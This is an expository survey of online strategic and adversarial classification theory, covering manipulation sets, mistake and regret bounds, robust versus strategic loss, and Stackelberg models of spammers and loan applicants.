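# Adversarial and game-theoretic models of the manipulator in online classification

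## Online classification when people can change their features

Online classification means sorting cases into two groups one at a time and learning the right answer for each case only after deciding. An email provider does this with a spam filter. Each message has features, such as the words in it, the number of links, and the age of the sending address. A classifier is a rule that turns any combination of features into one of two predictions, here "deliver" or "block". Each message also has a label, which is the truth about whether it is wanted mail or spam. Every night the provider adjusts the filter based on the day's errors. The theory simplifies this by assuming the provider can adjust the filter after every message.

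An online classifier makes yes-or-no predictions and learns from its errors. In strategic classification, the people being classified can change their features in response to the classifier, whereas the weather does not react to a forecast. A spammer whose messages are blocked may reword them, and loan applicants may take out extra credit cards to raise their credit scores, an example from *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024). Most models in the field assume that such changes leave the true label fixed, since rewording does not turn spam into wanted mail and an extra card does not make anyone likelier to repay. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020), whose running example is also a spam filter, distinguishes these edits from changes that alter the label, as when a college applicant becomes a better student.

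### One round, step by step

1. A selector picks the case that arrives: a message, with its true features and its label.
2. The learner (the provider) commits to a classifier.
3. The manipulator (the sender) changes the true features into reported features, or leaves them alone.
4. The learner predicts "deliver" or "block" by applying the classifier to the reported features.
5. The learner finds out the label, and has made a mistake if the prediction was wrong.

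Chen and colleagues use this order. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) have the learner commit to its filter first, so the selector can see it when choosing a message. The order makes no difference if the learner is deterministic, because a selector who knows its algorithm can work out the next filter in advance. It matters when the learner draws its filter at random. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, by Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), the selector sees the probabilities of the possible filters before choosing a message, and the sender then sees the filter that was drawn.

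### Who selects, who alters, and what the learner sees

Some papers use "adversary" for whoever acts in step 1, and others for whoever acts in step 3. Hutton and colleagues use it for whoever picks the arriving case, while Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, uses it for whoever perturbs an input to cause a misclassification. Calling the first the "selector" and the second the "manipulator" avoids confusing the two.

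The selector is usually a worst case and need not be a person. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) makes no assumption about which examples arrive or in what order, so its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses them. For a mail filter, a guarantee of this kind covers any stream of mail, including one designed to make the filter fail.

The manipulator receives the case that the selector has chosen and can change only the case's features, within limits. The models differ on why it changes them. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the manipulator makes whichever allowed edit serves it best. A footnote describes a fully adversarial manipulator, which would instead make the edit that maximises the learner's loss. This changes one line of the protocol and leaves the selector as hostile as before. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*,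 Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) let only spammers edit. They did not want a filter that works well only if honest senders game it too.

The selector and the manipulator can even work against each other. Suppose the selector picks a wanted newsletter that looks like spam, expecting the filter to block it. If the newsletter's author anticipates this and removes a few links, the newsletter gets through and the learner makes no mistake.

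In all these strategic models, the learner sees the reported features and the label after each round, but not the true features. For example, if a filter delivers a message with two links and the recipient marks it as spam, the provider cannot tell whether the spammer originally wrote two links or wrote six and cut four. The provider therefore cannot tell whether a filter that allowed only one link would have stopped the message. In Littlestone's setting nobody edits the features, so the learner can check afterwards how every other rule would have done on the same example.

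The standard protocols assume, however, that the learner always receives the label. This is reasonable for mail filtering if recipients report the filter's mistakes. It is less reasonable for loans, because a lender who rejects an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

Models also differ in how much the manipulator knows at step 3. Usually the learner publishes the classifier. Shao and colleagues also study people who know only past classifiers, like college applicants who rely on last year's admission cut-offs.

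### What a sender can change

If senders could turn any message into any other, all mail could look the same and no filter would work. Every model therefore limits the possible edits. The manipulation set of a case contains all the feature values its owner can give it, including those it already has. There are two usual ways to describe these sets.

In one model, a message's features are the coordinates of a point, and the sender can move that point by at most a distance δ. The manipulation set is then a ball of radius δ around the true features. Chen and colleagues use this model.

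A second model of manipulation is the manipulation graph, which Ahmadi and colleagues adopt from earlier work by Zhang and Conitzer. Each possible combination of features is a node, and an edge runs from x to x′ if a sender can change a message's features from x to x′. In the basic version, one change uses up the full benefit of a favourable decision, so nobody makes two in a row. The graph's maximum degree, Δ, is the largest number of changes available from any one node. Edges can also be one-way, in which case the number leaving a node may differ from the number entering it, and Shao and colleagues count the two separately. For example, each spam message might have only a few possible rewordings, while thousands of different messages can be turned into the same bland greeting.

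Joining every pair of points that lie within δ of each other turns the ball description into a graph. The manipulator's power is then measured by the graph's maximum degree Δ instead of the radius δ, and the two can grow at very different rates. For example, messages might have a hundred yes-or-no features, with distance being the number of features on which two messages differ. A sender who can flip any one feature has a ball of radius 1 and a degree of 100. A sender who can flip up to three has a ball of radius 3 and a degree of 166,750. A bound that grows with Δ can therefore be much larger for the second sender, although the radius has only tripled. Under either description, most of the theory assumes that the learner knows in advance which alterations are possible.

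### Mistake bounds when nobody edits

The standard for judging these algorithms, the mistake bound, comes from online classification without manipulation. It is the largest number of errors that an algorithm can make on any permitted sequence of cases, however long. It does not limit when the errors occur. Littlestone points out that a selector may repeat one easy example as often as it likes before presenting a new one.

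A finite bound requires some assumption, usually that the learner starts with a set of candidate classifiers, called the hypothesis class H, and that at least one of them makes no errors on the sequence. This is the realizable setting. The agnostic setting does not assume that H contains an error-free classifier.

For a finite class H in the realizable setting, the Halving algorithm keeps a list of all classifiers in H that agree with every label so far and predicts whatever the majority of the list predicts. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the list, and the perfect classifier is never removed. The number of mistakes therefore cannot exceed log₂|H|, where |H| is the number of classifiers in H. This limits the algorithm to nine mistakes with 1,000 classifiers and nineteen with a million.

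The proof of Halving's mistake bound works only if the learner would see the same features whichever classifier it used. Ahmadi and colleagues show that when senders change their features in response to the filter, Halving can err in every round.

Even without manipulation, the size of H is a crude guide to how many mistakes a learner will make. If each of 1,000 filters blocks one particular message and delivers everything else, Halving makes at most one mistake, because the first error identifies the correct filter. If the 1,000 filters instead use the same spam score and differ only in the cut-off above which they block, a selector can force nine mistakes by always sending a message whose score falls in the middle of the remaining cut-offs.

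The Littlestone dimension of H measures the difference. It is the depth of the deepest full tree of the following kind. Each node is a message with two branches below it, one for each label, and for every path from top to bottom, H contains a classifier that gives exactly the labels along that path. If such a tree has depth d, a selector can force d mistakes on any learner that does not randomise. The selector sends the message at the root, makes the label the opposite of whatever the learner predicts, follows the matching branch, and repeats. The resulting sequence is realizable because a classifier in H fits every label on the path.

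No selector can force more mistakes than the dimension. Littlestone's own algorithm keeps the same list as Halving, splits it by the two possible labels for the new message, and predicts the label whose group has the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have the dimension of the whole list, since joining their trees under a common root would give a deeper tree than the list allows. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining list by at least one. The dimension is exactly the best mistake bound that a learner can guarantee without randomising. It is never more than log₂|H|, and it can be finite for an infinite class. It can also be infinite for a simple class, such as cut-offs on a continuous spam score, where another cut-off always lies between any two and the selector can force mistakes forever.

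Randomising helps only a little here. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz note in *Agnostic Online Learning* that a selector can still force at least half the Littlestone dimension in expected mistakes. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) give the exact expected number the selector can force in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*. It is half the average length of a random path through a tree of the same kind, for the tree that makes this average largest.

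### Regret when no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic setting, a long enough sequence can force any number of mistakes, so the learner's errors are compared with OPT, the number of errors the best single classifier in H would have made on the whole sequence. The learner's regret is its number of errors minus OPT. The goal is for regret to grow more slowly than T, the number of rounds, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero.

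A learner that does not randomise cannot guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, even with two classifiers. Let H consist of "always block" and "always deliver", and let the label always be the opposite of the learner's prediction. The learner is then wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one of the two classifiers is wrong in each round, so the better one errs at most T/2 times, and the regret is at least T/2. Ben-David and colleagues, who trace this observation to Thomas Cover in 1965, follow the usual approach of letting the learner randomise and requiring the environment to fix the label before it sees the prediction.

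Under those conditions, they prove that expected regret can be kept to at most √(½ T ln|H|). With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 messages, that is about 186 more errors than the best filter makes, or just under two per cent of the mail. Over a million messages it is about 1,860, or a fifth of one per cent. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(T·d), where d is the Littlestone dimension. Filmus and colleagues sharpen the rate by replacing T with OPT, so a learner with a nearly perfect filter in its class has much lower regret. Hutton and colleagues, among others, compare their results for manipulated features with the rate of order √(T log|H|).

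When people can manipulate their features, the number of errors the best classifier would have made depends on who edits. Suppose spam scores run from 0 to 10, wanted mail truly scores 5 or less, spam truly scores 6 or more, and an edit can shift a score by up to 2. If nobody edits, a filter that delivers everything up to 5 is perfect. If every sender edits to get through, that filter lets in spam edited from 6 to 5, but a filter that delivers only up to 3 is perfect, because wanted mail at 5 can drop to 3 while spam at 6 can drop only to 4. If only spammers edit, as in the model of Dong and colleagues, no cut-off is perfect, because wanted mail stays at 5 while spam can drop to 4. No cut-off is perfect against a manipulator who tries to cause errors, either. The same mail can therefore fall in the realizable setting, where some classifier makes no errors, or the agnostic setting, where there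 may be no such classifier, depending on the assumptions about manipulation.

This gives two ways to count errors. Robust loss counts an error if any permitted alteration would cause one, while strategic loss counts an error only if the alteration the self-interested sender actually chooses causes one. Regret also has two versions. External regret tests the best fixed filter on the messages as senders reported them, while Stackelberg regret tests it on the messages they would have reported to that filter.

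### The manipulator as a player

The terms used for step 3 come from game theory. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits to an action first, and a follower sees it and best-responds. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is the natural solution to look for when the players move without seeing each other's choice.

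Dong and colleagues divide earlier research on manipulated data along these lines. In some of it, the learner and the manipulator play a zero-sum game, so every error by the learner is a gain for the manipulator. In other work, the learner is a leader and the manipulator a self-interested follower, who wants the message delivered and doesn't care how many errors the learner makes. The rest lets both move at once, with aims that conflict only in part, and studies the equilibria. In the Stackelberg (leader-follower) papers closest to their own, the game is played once and the learner knows the distribution of cases. A selector enters the model when the game is repeated and nothing is assumed about where the next message comes from.

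## The manipulator as an opponent who wants the classifier to fail

Learning theorists modeled adversaries who choose examples well before they modeled adversaries who manipulate them. In Littlestone's 1988 model, the adversary picks examples to cause as many mistakes as possible. Against the best algorithm, the number it can force is exactly the Littlestone dimension. It cannot alter the features, so the learner classifies each example as it was picked.

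Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an adversary corrupt some of the examples from which a learner trains. The adversary has unlimited computing power and can see the whole history of the learner's computation. A spammer instead changes the message that a trained filter has to classify.

### A spammer with costs of its own

When Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues wrote *Adversarial Classification* (2004), they knew of no systematic treatment of that second problem. In their model, wanted mail and spam arrive at random, each from its own fixed distribution, rather than being selected by an adversary. The manipulator may alter only the spam. Each change to a feature has a cost, and the manipulator earns a payoff when a spam message gets through. It therefore looks for the least costly set of changes that would get the message delivered, and makes them only if they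 cost less than the payoff. Otherwise it sends the message unchanged. Dalvi and colleagues justify this limit on the grounds that a spammer will not edit a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

The 2004 model is adversarial in a looser sense than the title suggests. In its experiments, the filter loses 1 point for delivering spam and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking wanted mail. The manipulator gains 20 points when spam gets through and nothing when the filter blocks wanted mail, so it has no interest in the error that hurts the filter most. It also accepts only a limited loss to get spam through. By the definitions in the previous section, it is a self-interested player who best-responds to a known filter, which makes the model as much a forerunner of the strategic view as of the adversarial one.

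The learner in this model moves last. It starts with an ordinary naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. The spammer edits messages to get past that filter, and the learner then works out which original messages the spammer would have turned into the one it now sees. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. When spammers could add words at a penalty of 1 per word, the ordinary filter missed all 481 spam messages, up from 94 without the edits. The adapted filter missed 93 and blocked no wanted mail.

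They guarantee optimal play only against a spammer who follows the predicted strategy, and they assume that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, which they concede is unlikely in practice. They give no bound on the damage if the spammer does something else. When they let the two sides keep adapting, the word-adding game never settled. Spammers added the most innocent-looking words, the filter stopped treating those words as innocent, spammers dropped them, and the words looked innocent again.

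### Deleted and corrupted features

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) models an opponent that incurs no penalty for its changes and aims only to harm the classifier. After training, the opponent sees the classifier and can set up to K features of each message to zero, choosing them separately for each message. The opponent need not be a person; the paper's examples include dead pixels in a camera and a word such as "hurricane" that marks spam one month and disappears the next. The paper considers planning for random deletions, but features may not disappear at random, and a learner that plans for the worst case doesn't need to model how they disappear.

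Globerson and Roweis use a linear classifier, which adds up the weighted features and predicts from the sign of the total. For any fixed weights, the opponent's worst deletion is to remove the K features that contribute most to the right answer. The learner picks the weights that minimise the total penalty after these deletions, plus a term that keeps the weights small. The penalty is the hinge loss, which rises steadily once an example comes too close to the wrong side and is never less than the number of errors. They turned this into a quadratic program, a standard form that optimisation software solves efficiently. The solution is the best possible against worst-case deletion on the training messages, but they proved nothing about new messages.

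Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, filled that gap and gave the opponent a finer budget. Each feature has a value, and the opponent may delete any set of features whose total value is at most N. It chooses afresh for every message and knows how the classifier works. If messages arrive at random, then with high probability the worst-case error rate on new mail is at most

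ℓ + √(2ℓβ/(m − 1)) + 2β/(m − 1).

Here m is the number of training messages, ℓ is the share of them that the classifier would get wrong, or get right by less than a chosen safety margin, after some permitted deletion, and β grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The analysis also covers corruption, where the opponent chooses which features to spoil but the false values are random. If many features carry overlapping information, the evidence in the intact ones grows in proportion to their number, while the random noise grows only with its square root. With enough features, corruption therefore does little more damage than deletion.

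The online version also drops the assumption of random arrival. Messages can come in any order, so the selector is worst-case, and the manipulator deletes features from each one. The learner runs a variant of the Perceptron, a 1958 algorithm that shifts its weights whenever it does badly on an example. Its average penalty exceeds that of the best fixed linear classifier by at most C√(2(n + 1)/m), where n is the number of features, m is now the number of rounds and C is a cap on every weight. With 57 features and C = 1, the excess is at most about 0.11 per message after 10,000 messages and 0.011 after a million. The update uses only the surviving features and the label, so the learner never has to see the original message, but the analysis assumes that the opponent makes the most damaging deletion.

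The cap on weights stops a classifier from relying on a few features. Dekel and colleagues showed why this helps on artificial data. They generated data with 20 ordinary features, flipped a fifth of the labels, and then added two features that copied the final label. A standard support vector machine, a widely used linear method, made no errors when they deleted one of the copies, but its error rate rose to 47.7 per cent, close to random guessing, when they deleted both. Their method stayed at 22 per cent, slightly above the lowest possible rate.

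### Robust loss and the minimax problem

These deletion models are special cases of one definition. Let U(x) be the manipulation set of a case with true features x and label y. The robust loss of a classifier h on that case is

ℓ_U(h, (x, y)) = max over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y],

where the bracket equals 1 if h gets z wrong and 0 if it gets z right. Learning then becomes a minimax problem:

minimise over h the average, over cases (x, y), of the maximum over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y].

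The learner does the minimising and the manipulator the maximising. The selector appears only in the word "average", as the source of the cases.

With random arrival, this problem has a well-developed theory. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that a learner can reach low robust loss for any manipulation set whenever H has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The learner may need to output a classifier from outside H, and sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. In *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022), they noted that a finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary.

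*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) moves towards the online setting. In one of its models, messages arrive at random and an attacker who knows the current filter alters them. The learner does not know the manipulation set, but it sees each altered message, makes a prediction and then learns the label. If some classifier in H has zero robust loss, the number of successful attacks on Littlestone's ordinary algorithm is at most the Littlestone dimension of H, whatever the manipulation set. This is because the perfect classifier is right on every permitted alteration, so the altered messages that the learner sees form an ordinary realizable sequence.

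That step does not depend on random arrival, so the bound also holds against a worst-case selector. For the same reason, the Halving algorithm regains its bound of log₂|H| mistakes, which it loses when senders are self-interested. With self-interested senders, the perfect classifier only has to be right on the edits they would make in response to it. It can be wrong on edits they made to get past another classifier, and Halving may then discard it.

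A learner that knows exactly what clean mail looks like can still be fooled repeatedly. For a class of n cut-offs, Montasser and colleagues constructed a distribution of mail on which every learner suffers at least ½ log₂(n − 1) successful attacks for some choice of manipulation set and attacker. With 1,025 cut-offs, that is at least five attacks.

### The exact number of mistakes

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) gives the exact number of mistakes that a worst-case selector and a worst-case manipulator can together force on a learner that knows the manipulation sets. One adversary plays both roles, and each round goes as follows.

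1. The adversary shows the learner the reported features z.
2. The learner predicts a label.
3. The adversary reveals true features x and a label y. It may choose any x whose manipulation set contains z.
4. The learner has made a mistake if its prediction differs from y.

Because the adversary can foresee what a deterministic learner will predict, Ashkezari treats the game as equivalent to one in which the learner commits to a classifier, the adversary picks x and y, and the learner incurs the robust loss. A sequence is realizable if some classifier in H has zero robust loss on every example in it.

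Step 3 makes a strong assumption in the learner's favor. In spam filtering, the mail provider would have to see the spammer's message before the spammer altered it. The assumption fits cases where the true data become available later, as when a hospital diagnoses a patient with some test results missing and runs those tests the next day.

The learner's task is difficult because many different originals could have been altered into the same z. Ashkezari first solves an easier problem, the orientation game. The adversary shows the learner two messages, x⁰ and x¹, that could both be altered into the same message. Either x⁰ is the true message, with label 0 (deliver), or x¹ is, with label 1 (block). The learner guesses which, and the adversary then reveals the answer.

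The key quantity in this game is the depth of a tree, as in Littlestone's theory. Here, each node holds a pair of messages with overlapping manipulation sets, and its two branches represent the two possible answers. H shatters the tree if, for every path from root to leaf, some classifier in H is right on every permitted alteration of every message revealed along the path. The adversarial Littlestone dimension, written L_U(H), is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters. If messages cannot be altered, the two messages at each node must be identical, and the definition reduces to Littlestone's.

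Littlestone's proofs of the lower and upper bounds both extend to this setting. The adversary forces L_U(H) mistakes by moving down such a tree, choosing the branch that contradicts the learner's guess at each step. The learner keeps a list of the classifiers with no robust loss so far and, for each new pair, predicts the answer that would leave the list with the larger dimension, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

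Ashkezari then turns this strategy into one for the original game. When z arrives, the learner lists every message that could have become z and that some surviving classifier labels robustly. A message that could be labeled either "deliver" or "block" is listed once for each label. The learner uses the orientation strategy to compare each "deliver" candidate with each "block" candidate. If one candidate wins all its comparisons, the learner predicts that candidate's label, and otherwise it predicts 1. Two candidates with opposite labels cannot both win all their comparisons, because they are compared with each other. If the prediction is wrong, the true message, which was among the candidates, must have lost at least one comparison, or the learner would have predicted its label. That lost comparison is a mistake in the orientation game, and the learner feeds it back to the orientation strategy.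 The learner therefore makes no more mistakes in the original game than in the orientation game, and the optimal mistake bound is exactly L_U(H). Ashkezari proves the same equality for problems with more than two labels.

For example, suppose the classifiers are cut-offs on a spam score that runs from 0 up to, but not including, 10, and senders can change the decimals of a score but not its whole-number part. Without editing, the Littlestone dimension of these cut-offs is infinite. With editing, a cut-off at 4.5 has a robust error on any message that scores between 4 and 5, because the sender can move it to either side. A classifier with no robust errors must treat each whole-number band that appears in the sequence as a unit, so the adversary has only ten bands to search. A full tree of depth three needs seven bands and one of depth four needs fifteen, so L_U(H) is 3.

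So a more powerful manipulator can lead to fewer mistakes, and L_U(H) never exceeds the ordinary Littlestone dimension. Replacing the pair at each node of Ashkezari's tree with one alteration that both messages share gives an ordinary Littlestone tree of the same depth. L_U(H) is low because the realizable assumption becomes more demanding as the manipulation sets grow. If senders could turn any message into any other, L_U(H) would be at most 1, because a classifier that is robustly right on a single message would have to give every message the same label. Hardly any real stream of mail would then satisfy the assumption.

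### When no classifier is perfect, or the manipulation set is uncertain

In the agnostic setting, Ashkezari defines regret as the learner's mistakes minus the total robust loss of the best classifier in H. That classifier incurs a loss whenever some alteration could have fooled it, while the learner is judged only on the alteration the adversary made. A randomising learner that knows the number of rounds T can keep its expected regret to the order of √(T · L_U(H) · log T). No learner can guarantee regret below the order of √(T · L_U(H)). The two bounds differ by a factor of √(log T), about three for 10,000 rounds, and Ashkezari leaves open whether this gap can be closed.

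The upper bound comes from running many copies of the realizable algorithm, each learning from a different set of at most L_U(H) rounds and ignoring the rest. One copy learns only from the rounds where the best classifier is robustly right and the algorithm errs. It makes at most L_U(H) mistakes on the rounds where the best classifier is robustly right, and at worst it errs on all the others, so its total number of mistakes is at most L_U(H) plus that classifier's robust loss. A learner that randomises among N copies can achieve regret of the order of √(T log N) against the best one. There are about T^L_U(H) copies, which gives the stated rate.

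Ashkezari also covers a learner that is unsure how senders can manipulate. The learner knows only that the true manipulation sets belong to one of |G| candidate descriptions, and that some classifier has zero robust loss under the true one. It runs one copy of the algorithm for each description and predicts with the majority. It drops every copy that errs and restarts with all of them when none are left. The learner makes at most log₂|G| mistakes per pass. The copy with the true description is dropped only when it errs, which happens at most L times, where L is the dimension under that description. The total is therefore at most (L + 1) log₂|G| mistakes, or twelve with eight descriptions and L = 3. A randomised method has an expected total of at most L* plus terms of the order of √(L* log|G|) and log|G|, where L* is the largest dimension under any of the descriptions. This bound is better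 when the dimensions are similar, but it gives no guarantee if one of them is infinite.

If H has a finite Littlestone dimension, the argument of Montasser and colleagues gives a bound without such a list of candidate descriptions and without revealing the true features. The list matters for classes like the score cut-offs, whose Littlestone dimension is infinite. Ashkezari leaves open whether a learner can reach L_U(H) itself without ever seeing the true features.

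### The case for assuming the worst, and its price

The builder of a filter usually knows little about why people alter their features. Most spammers want their messages delivered, but a competitor might want a firm's newsletter blocked, and a software fault can alter features without any motive. Dalvi's adapted filter depends on figures for what each edit costs a spammer and what each delivered message earns, which the builder would have to guess.

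Manipulators change their behaviour whatever their motives, so a guarantee that assumes one pattern of behaviour stops holding when the pattern changes. Dalvi and colleagues describe spammers who first inserted innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation, then moved on to new tricks when filters caught up. Montasser and colleagues cite 2018 work by Athalye and others showing that a classifier trained against one attack may easily fail against another.

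A bound on robust loss avoids both problems because it holds whatever the sender's motive. Anything a sender does is some alteration in the manipulation set, and robust loss counts an error if any alteration in that set would fool the classifier. The builder therefore needs to know what alterations senders can make, but not why they make them. If a filter's robust error rate is 3 per cent, its actual error rate on the same mail is at most 3 per cent, whether senders are greedy, malicious, clumsy or inactive.

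One objection to modeling the manipulator as an opponent who wants the classifier to fail is that it is too pessimistic. Senders of wanted newsletters do not try to get them blocked, and a spammer will make few edits if each one reduces the spammer's gain. A learner that plans only for the worst case also discards useful information. In Dalvi's test, manipulation helped the adapted filter avoid blocking wanted mail. Spammers seldom left their messages unaltered, so a message that looked like unedited spam was probably wanted mail, and the number of wanted messages blocked fell from two to none. A filter that must withstand every alteration may also be less accurate, because it may have to give up distinctions that self-interested senders would have left intact.

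Defenders of the adversarial view can reply that the manipulation set controls the degree of pessimism. A builder who is confident that no spammer will add more than twenty words can put that limit into the set and leave out the rest of the theory about the spammer's finances. In Globerson and Roweis's digit-recognition tests, which deleted fifty random pixels from images of 4s and 7s, planning for about 25 worst-case deletions gave the best results. Being less pessimistic can also make the problem harder to solve. When Globerson and Roweis weakened the opponent by requiring it to delete the same features from every message, they no longer had an efficient method.

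Dekel and colleagues add that a classifier which tolerates malicious damage will also tolerate accidental damage, such as a contaminated blood sample. Against spammers, a robust classifier lasts longer before it needs replacing, which gives its builders more time to respond, but they do not expect any classifier to defeat spammers permanently.

How well these replies work depends on the manipulation set, and choosing it takes judgement. When Dekel and colleagues gave every pixel of a handwritten digit the same value, even a small deletion budget let the opponent defeat every classifier they tested, including their own. They got useful results by giving informative pixels a higher value, so that the opponent could delete fewer of them. They justified this by suggesting that an engineer could protect the important pixels with more reliable sensors. A mail provider has no comparable way to stop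 a spammer from changing the most informative words.

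## The manipulator as a self-interested follower

A fraudster who exploits stolen account details wants to make money, which is different from wanting an email provider's filter to fail. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) used this example to argue that the worst-case view is often too pessimistic. They modelled the interaction as a Stackelberg game in which the learner leads and the manipulator, whom this literature usually calls the agent, follows.

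An agent with true features x who reports z receives

u(z) = value of the prediction h(z) − cost of changing x into z,

and a best response is any z that makes this as large as possible. Leaving the features alone costs nothing.

### One applicant's best response

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of 650 or more. Approval is worth $400 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $10 in fees and effort. An applicant whose true score is 620 can reach 650 for $300, for a gain of $100. A smaller increase costs money and still ends in rejection, and each point beyond 650 costs another $10 with no added benefit. The best response is therefore to report exactly 650. An applicant whose true score is 600 would have to spend $500 to get an approval worth $400, and so does not raise the score.

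An applicant at 610 would spend exactly $400 and is indifferent, so the model needs a rule for ties. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, assume that an indifferent agent does not move. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, assume that it does, as do Ahmadi and colleagues, whose agents prefer a positive prediction when payoffs are equal. Brückner and Scheffer have the learner prepare for whichever of the follower's best responses would hurt the learner most, so worst-case reasoning applies only to ties. Ties can also occur between equally cheap ways of getting approved. The agent's choice among these never changes whether the prediction is right, but it does change which features the learner sees.

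If z is the agent's best response to h, strategic loss can be written as

ℓ_str(h, (x, y)) = 1[h(z) ≠ y].

On a manipulation graph, this means that a classifier errs on an applicant who will not repay if it approves their true features or any neighbouring ones, and on an applicant who will repay if it approves none of these. Hutton and colleagues point out that manipulation can therefore hurt the learner only through applicants whose true label is negative. When a reliable applicant manipulates their features to pass the cut-off, the lender correctly approves someone it would otherwise have rejected.

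A lender can allow for applicants raising their scores by setting a higher cut-off. Suppose scores are whole numbers, people repay exactly when their true score is at least 640, and raising a score by 40 points costs an applicant exactly what the loan is worth to them. If applicants who are indifferent choose to raise their scores, a cut-off of 680 makes no errors, because someone at 640 needs 40 points to reach it and someone at 639 needs 41. If indifferent applicants stay put, the right cut-off is 679. Robust loss still records errors at either cut-off, because it counts any change of up to 40 points as possible, so an applicant at 700 who would repay could drop to 660 and be rejected. Strategic loss records no error for that applicant, who has no reason to pay for a lower score.

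### A spam filter and a single sender

Brückner and Scheffer merged all senders, honest and abusive, into one follower. The learner chooses the weights of a linear filter, anticipating how the follower will react. The follower then shifts each training message to minimise its own loss plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance of the shift. This places one optimisation problem inside another. Such problems are NP-hard even when every part is linear, meaning that an efficient method for all of them would also efficiently solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution.

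If the follower's loss is convex and smooth, and messages can move anywhere in the feature space, the follower's best response shifts each message along the direction of the filter's weights. One equation per message can then replace the follower's optimization problem, and standard software can find a solution, though it may be only locally optimal.

The follower's loss function defines its motive. If that function is the negative of the learner's, the game is zero-sum, as in the worst-case models. If it is the spam score, the follower wants its message delivered and doesn't care whether the filter is right. Shen and colleagues list this paper among models whose manipulators want to mislead the learner and don't care which label they get, but that describes only the zero-sum version.

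Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 old emails at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections, each cut into 20 successive periods. They scored each filter on a combination of how much spam it caught and how much of what it blocked was spam. A filter that assumed a delivery-seeking sender did significantly better than the zero-sum version in 48 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. It did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. The advantage nearly disappeared on a collection that spanned only about three months, presumably because the mail hardly changed. The senders had never faced the filters in the test, so the results show how well each filter worked as spam changed over time, not how spammers would have reacted to the filter.

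The model also reproduced a difference between senders of spam and senders of wanted mail that was not built into it. The follower faced the same penalty for editing either kind of message, but at the lowest penalty tested it made about 32 word changes per spam message and 3 per wanted message. Wanted mail mostly gets through anyway, so the follower gains little by changing it.

### The Jury and the Contestant

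Hardt and colleagues begin with a finding that the number of books in a household predicts how well the children do at school. If a school used this in admissions, parents could buy books and leave them unread. In the paper's game, Jury publishes a classifier f, and Contestant, whose case x comes from a fixed distribution, may change it to y at a cost c(x, y). Predictions are +1 and −1, so acceptance is worth 2, and Contestant changes the case only if the cost is below 2. In the loan example, one unit would be $200.

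Jury's payoff is the probability that its prediction on the altered case matches the true label of the original. Hardt and colleagues define the strategic maximum as the highest payoff Jury can get with complete knowledge. In the more realistic version of the game, Jury knows the cost function and has a sample of unaltered, labelled cases.

Their main positive result is for separable costs. In the simplest case, every possible set of features has a price g, and moving from x to y costs the increase in price, or nothing if the price falls:

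c(x, y) = max{0, g(y) − g(x)}.

Let s be the smallest value of g among the features that f accepts. A Contestant at x can be accepted exactly when g(x) is greater than s − 2. Nothing else about f affects who is accepted, so Jury loses nothing by switching to the rule "accept all features whose value of g is at least s", and only has to choose s. The algorithm takes candidate values of s from the sample, counts the errors each would make if everyone with g(x) above s − 2 were accepted, and keeps the one with the fewest.

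The rule that decides who deserves acceptance can even be too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn, because Jury never tries to learn it. Whatever the rule, about 400,000 unaltered examples satisfy the theorem's condition for coming within ten percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95 per cent confidence. That maximum may be low, because every published classifier ends up sorting people by price, and price may be only weakly related to merit.

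*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, under separable costs, moving between any two sets of features must be free in at least one direction. Suppose the cost depends on the total value of a family's books and music lessons. A family with many books and no lessons could then become one with few books and many lessons at no cost, as if it could trade in the books for lessons. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) criticises linear costs on similar grounds and trains with general convex costs instead. In its version of Hardt and colleagues' spam test, a classifier that ignored strategic behaviour was 81 per cent accurate on unaltered data but about 54 per cent accurate once people responded, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

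Hardt and colleagues knew that their cost function would be wrong in practice. They tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They gave the algorithm one cost function and had simulated spammers respond according to another. The algorithm still beat a support vector machine, even when there was little gaming. The spammers best-responded exactly, so the test checks for wrong assumptions about costs but not about how people behave.

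The method extends to cost functions that are the minimum of k separable functions, but its running time then grows like m^k, where m is the number of examples. Any cost function on a finite set of cases has this form, though k may be as large as the square of the number of cases.

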